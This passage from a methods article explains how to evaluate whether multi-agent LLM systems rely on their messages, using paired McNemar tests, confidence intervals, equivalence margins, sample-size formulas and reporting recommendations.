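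An agent has no reason to read a message that only repeats what it already knows, so an evaluator shouldn't count skipping one as a fault. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* even treats skipping such messages as a way to save time. The evaluator should instead check whether the agent uses messages when it needs them. Zhu's two sets of tasks help with this check because messages were optional in one and necessary in the other. Ignoring a partner may be sensible if the agent does so only when messages are optional, but not when it needs the information.

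A partner's reaction can also hide the effect of an altered message. Suppose a false message sends an agent to the kitchen, and its partner notices and calls it back. The final score may hardly change, although the agent obeyed the false message immediately. To measure the agent's own response, the researcher can replay the dialogue up to the altered message and record only the next action, as in the airplane-mode example.

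Zhu's experiment worked this way. The executor made a single choice without any prior feedback, so the experiment couldn't test whether a team would have noticed and corrected a mistake. Replaying the rest of a recorded dialogue wouldn't help, because the partner's recorded replies would no longer match what the agent had said. The researcher should instead let both agents continue live from the altered message, and report the change in the next action separately from the change in the final score.

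### An example with 200 episodes

Suppose a pair of agents plays the same 200 episodes twice, once with messages and once without. Suppose also that 24 episodes succeed only with messages and 10 succeed only without them.

| | Success without messages | Failure without messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with messages | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Failure with messages | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 106 | 94 | 200 |

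The success rate is 60% with messages and 53% without, a difference of 7 points. Only the 34 episodes with different outcomes contribute to this difference. Write b for the 24, c for the 10 and n for the 200. The standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(34 − 0.98) / 200 = 0.0287.

The 95% interval is 0.07 ± 1.96 × 0.0287, or about 1.4 to 12.6 points.

McNemar's test asks whether a split as uneven as 24 to 10 would be surprising if messages made no difference. Its statistic is

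(b − c)² / (b + c) = 14² / 34 = 5.76,

which gives p = 0.016. There are several versions of the test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend against the common exact version and the one with a continuity correction, because both too often miss real differences. They prefer a variant called mid-p, which gives 0.017 here. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the corrected version when more than 25 or so outcomes differ, which would give 0.026. The choice doesn't affect the conclusion in this example, but it could in a closer case, so the researcher should make it in advance.

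Matching the episodes makes a large difference. If the researcher treated the two sets of results as unrelated samples, the interval would run from −2.7 to 16.7 points and the effect would look uncertain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing scores question by question whenever two models answer the same questions.

These calculations assume that the 200 episodes are independent. If they consist of 40 tasks with five attempts each, they contain less information than 200 different tasks. Miller shows how to adjust the standard error for such groups, and on one reading test the adjusted standard error was three times larger. In the 200-episode example, an increase of a quarter would make the interval include zero. Zhu's main experiment has 960 matched runs for each team size but only 48 pairs of tasks, and its intervals account for this.

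The researcher also cannot conclude that messages caused the success of the 24 episodes, because language models usually answer with some randomness. If an agent had a 90% chance of success in every episode, two identical runs would have different outcomes 18% of the time, slightly more than the 17% in this example. To find out which episodes depend on messages, the researcher has to repeat each condition several times. Miller advises against making the model less random for this purpose, because that can change the behaviour under study.

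### Why a null result needs a margin

Now suppose that 18 episodes succeed only with messages and 16 only without them. The difference is 1 point, and McNemar's statistic is 0.12. The test has failed to find a difference, which doesn't show that messages don't matter. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that this can happen because there is no meaningful difference or because the data are too few or too variable to reveal one.

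To claim that messages make no meaningful difference, the researcher has to decide in advance what size of difference would matter. Say she sets a margin of 5 points in either direction. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out both a benefit and a loss of more than 5 points. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the standard procedure of two one-sided tests. At the usual 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin. Here the interval runs from −3.8 to 5.8 points, so the result is inconclusive. It would fit inside a margin of 6 points, but choosing that margin after seeing the data would invalidate the test.

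Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of episodes needed:

n = ( (1.645 + 0.842) √d / m )²,

where d is the share of episodes whose outcomes differ and m is the margin. The two constants correspond to a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the true difference is zero. With d = 34/200 = 0.17, a margin of 5 points requires 421 episodes and a margin of 2 points requires 2,628. Any true difference other than zero would raise these numbers. Singh developed the calculation for comparing a compressed language model with its original, but it applies equally to a pair of agents with and without messages.

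Few experiments on communicating agents are this large. Zhang and Emu chose a margin of 1 point, and none of the intervals they plotted for the value of the right content or of a separate agent fitted inside it. They therefore did not claim equivalence, even where an effect was close to zero. In a very large experiment, by contrast, a difference may be statistically significant but well within the margin, which means that messages have a real effect too small to matter.

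Even when two scores are equivalent, gains on some questions may have canceled losses on others. Singh collected 145 comparisons in which a compressed model and its original had identical scores, and in 128 of them the two models got different questions right. To claim that an agent ignores messages, a researcher needs to show that swapping them barely changes its actions, with a set margin for the change in actions as well as the change in score.

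### What to publish

A report on a new system should include enough for readers to check whether the agents used their messages:

- The scores of the trivial agents, the no-message baseline and the solo agent, next to the system's own score, with the steps, computation and training that each received.
- The exact altered messages, the method of choosing swaps, and the results for paraphrases and other controls.
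- The number of episodes that changed in each direction as well as the net difference. In the example, this means reporting the 24 and the 10 alongside the 7 points.
- The interval for each difference, the number of distinct tasks and the number of attempts at each.
- The margin for any claim that messages made no difference, with evidence that the researchers chose it before seeing the results.
- The rules for reading answers from the agents' text. Singh found that changing only these rules moved one model's score in school mathematics from 23.2% to 56.6%. Zhang and Emu keep unreadable answers in the analysis and score them as zero, which prevents a condition from looking better because its failures have disappeared.
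- The transcript and outcome of every episode in every condition. With these, readers could have resolved the conflicting episode counts in the household-robot study. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none came with results for the individual questions on which the claim rested.
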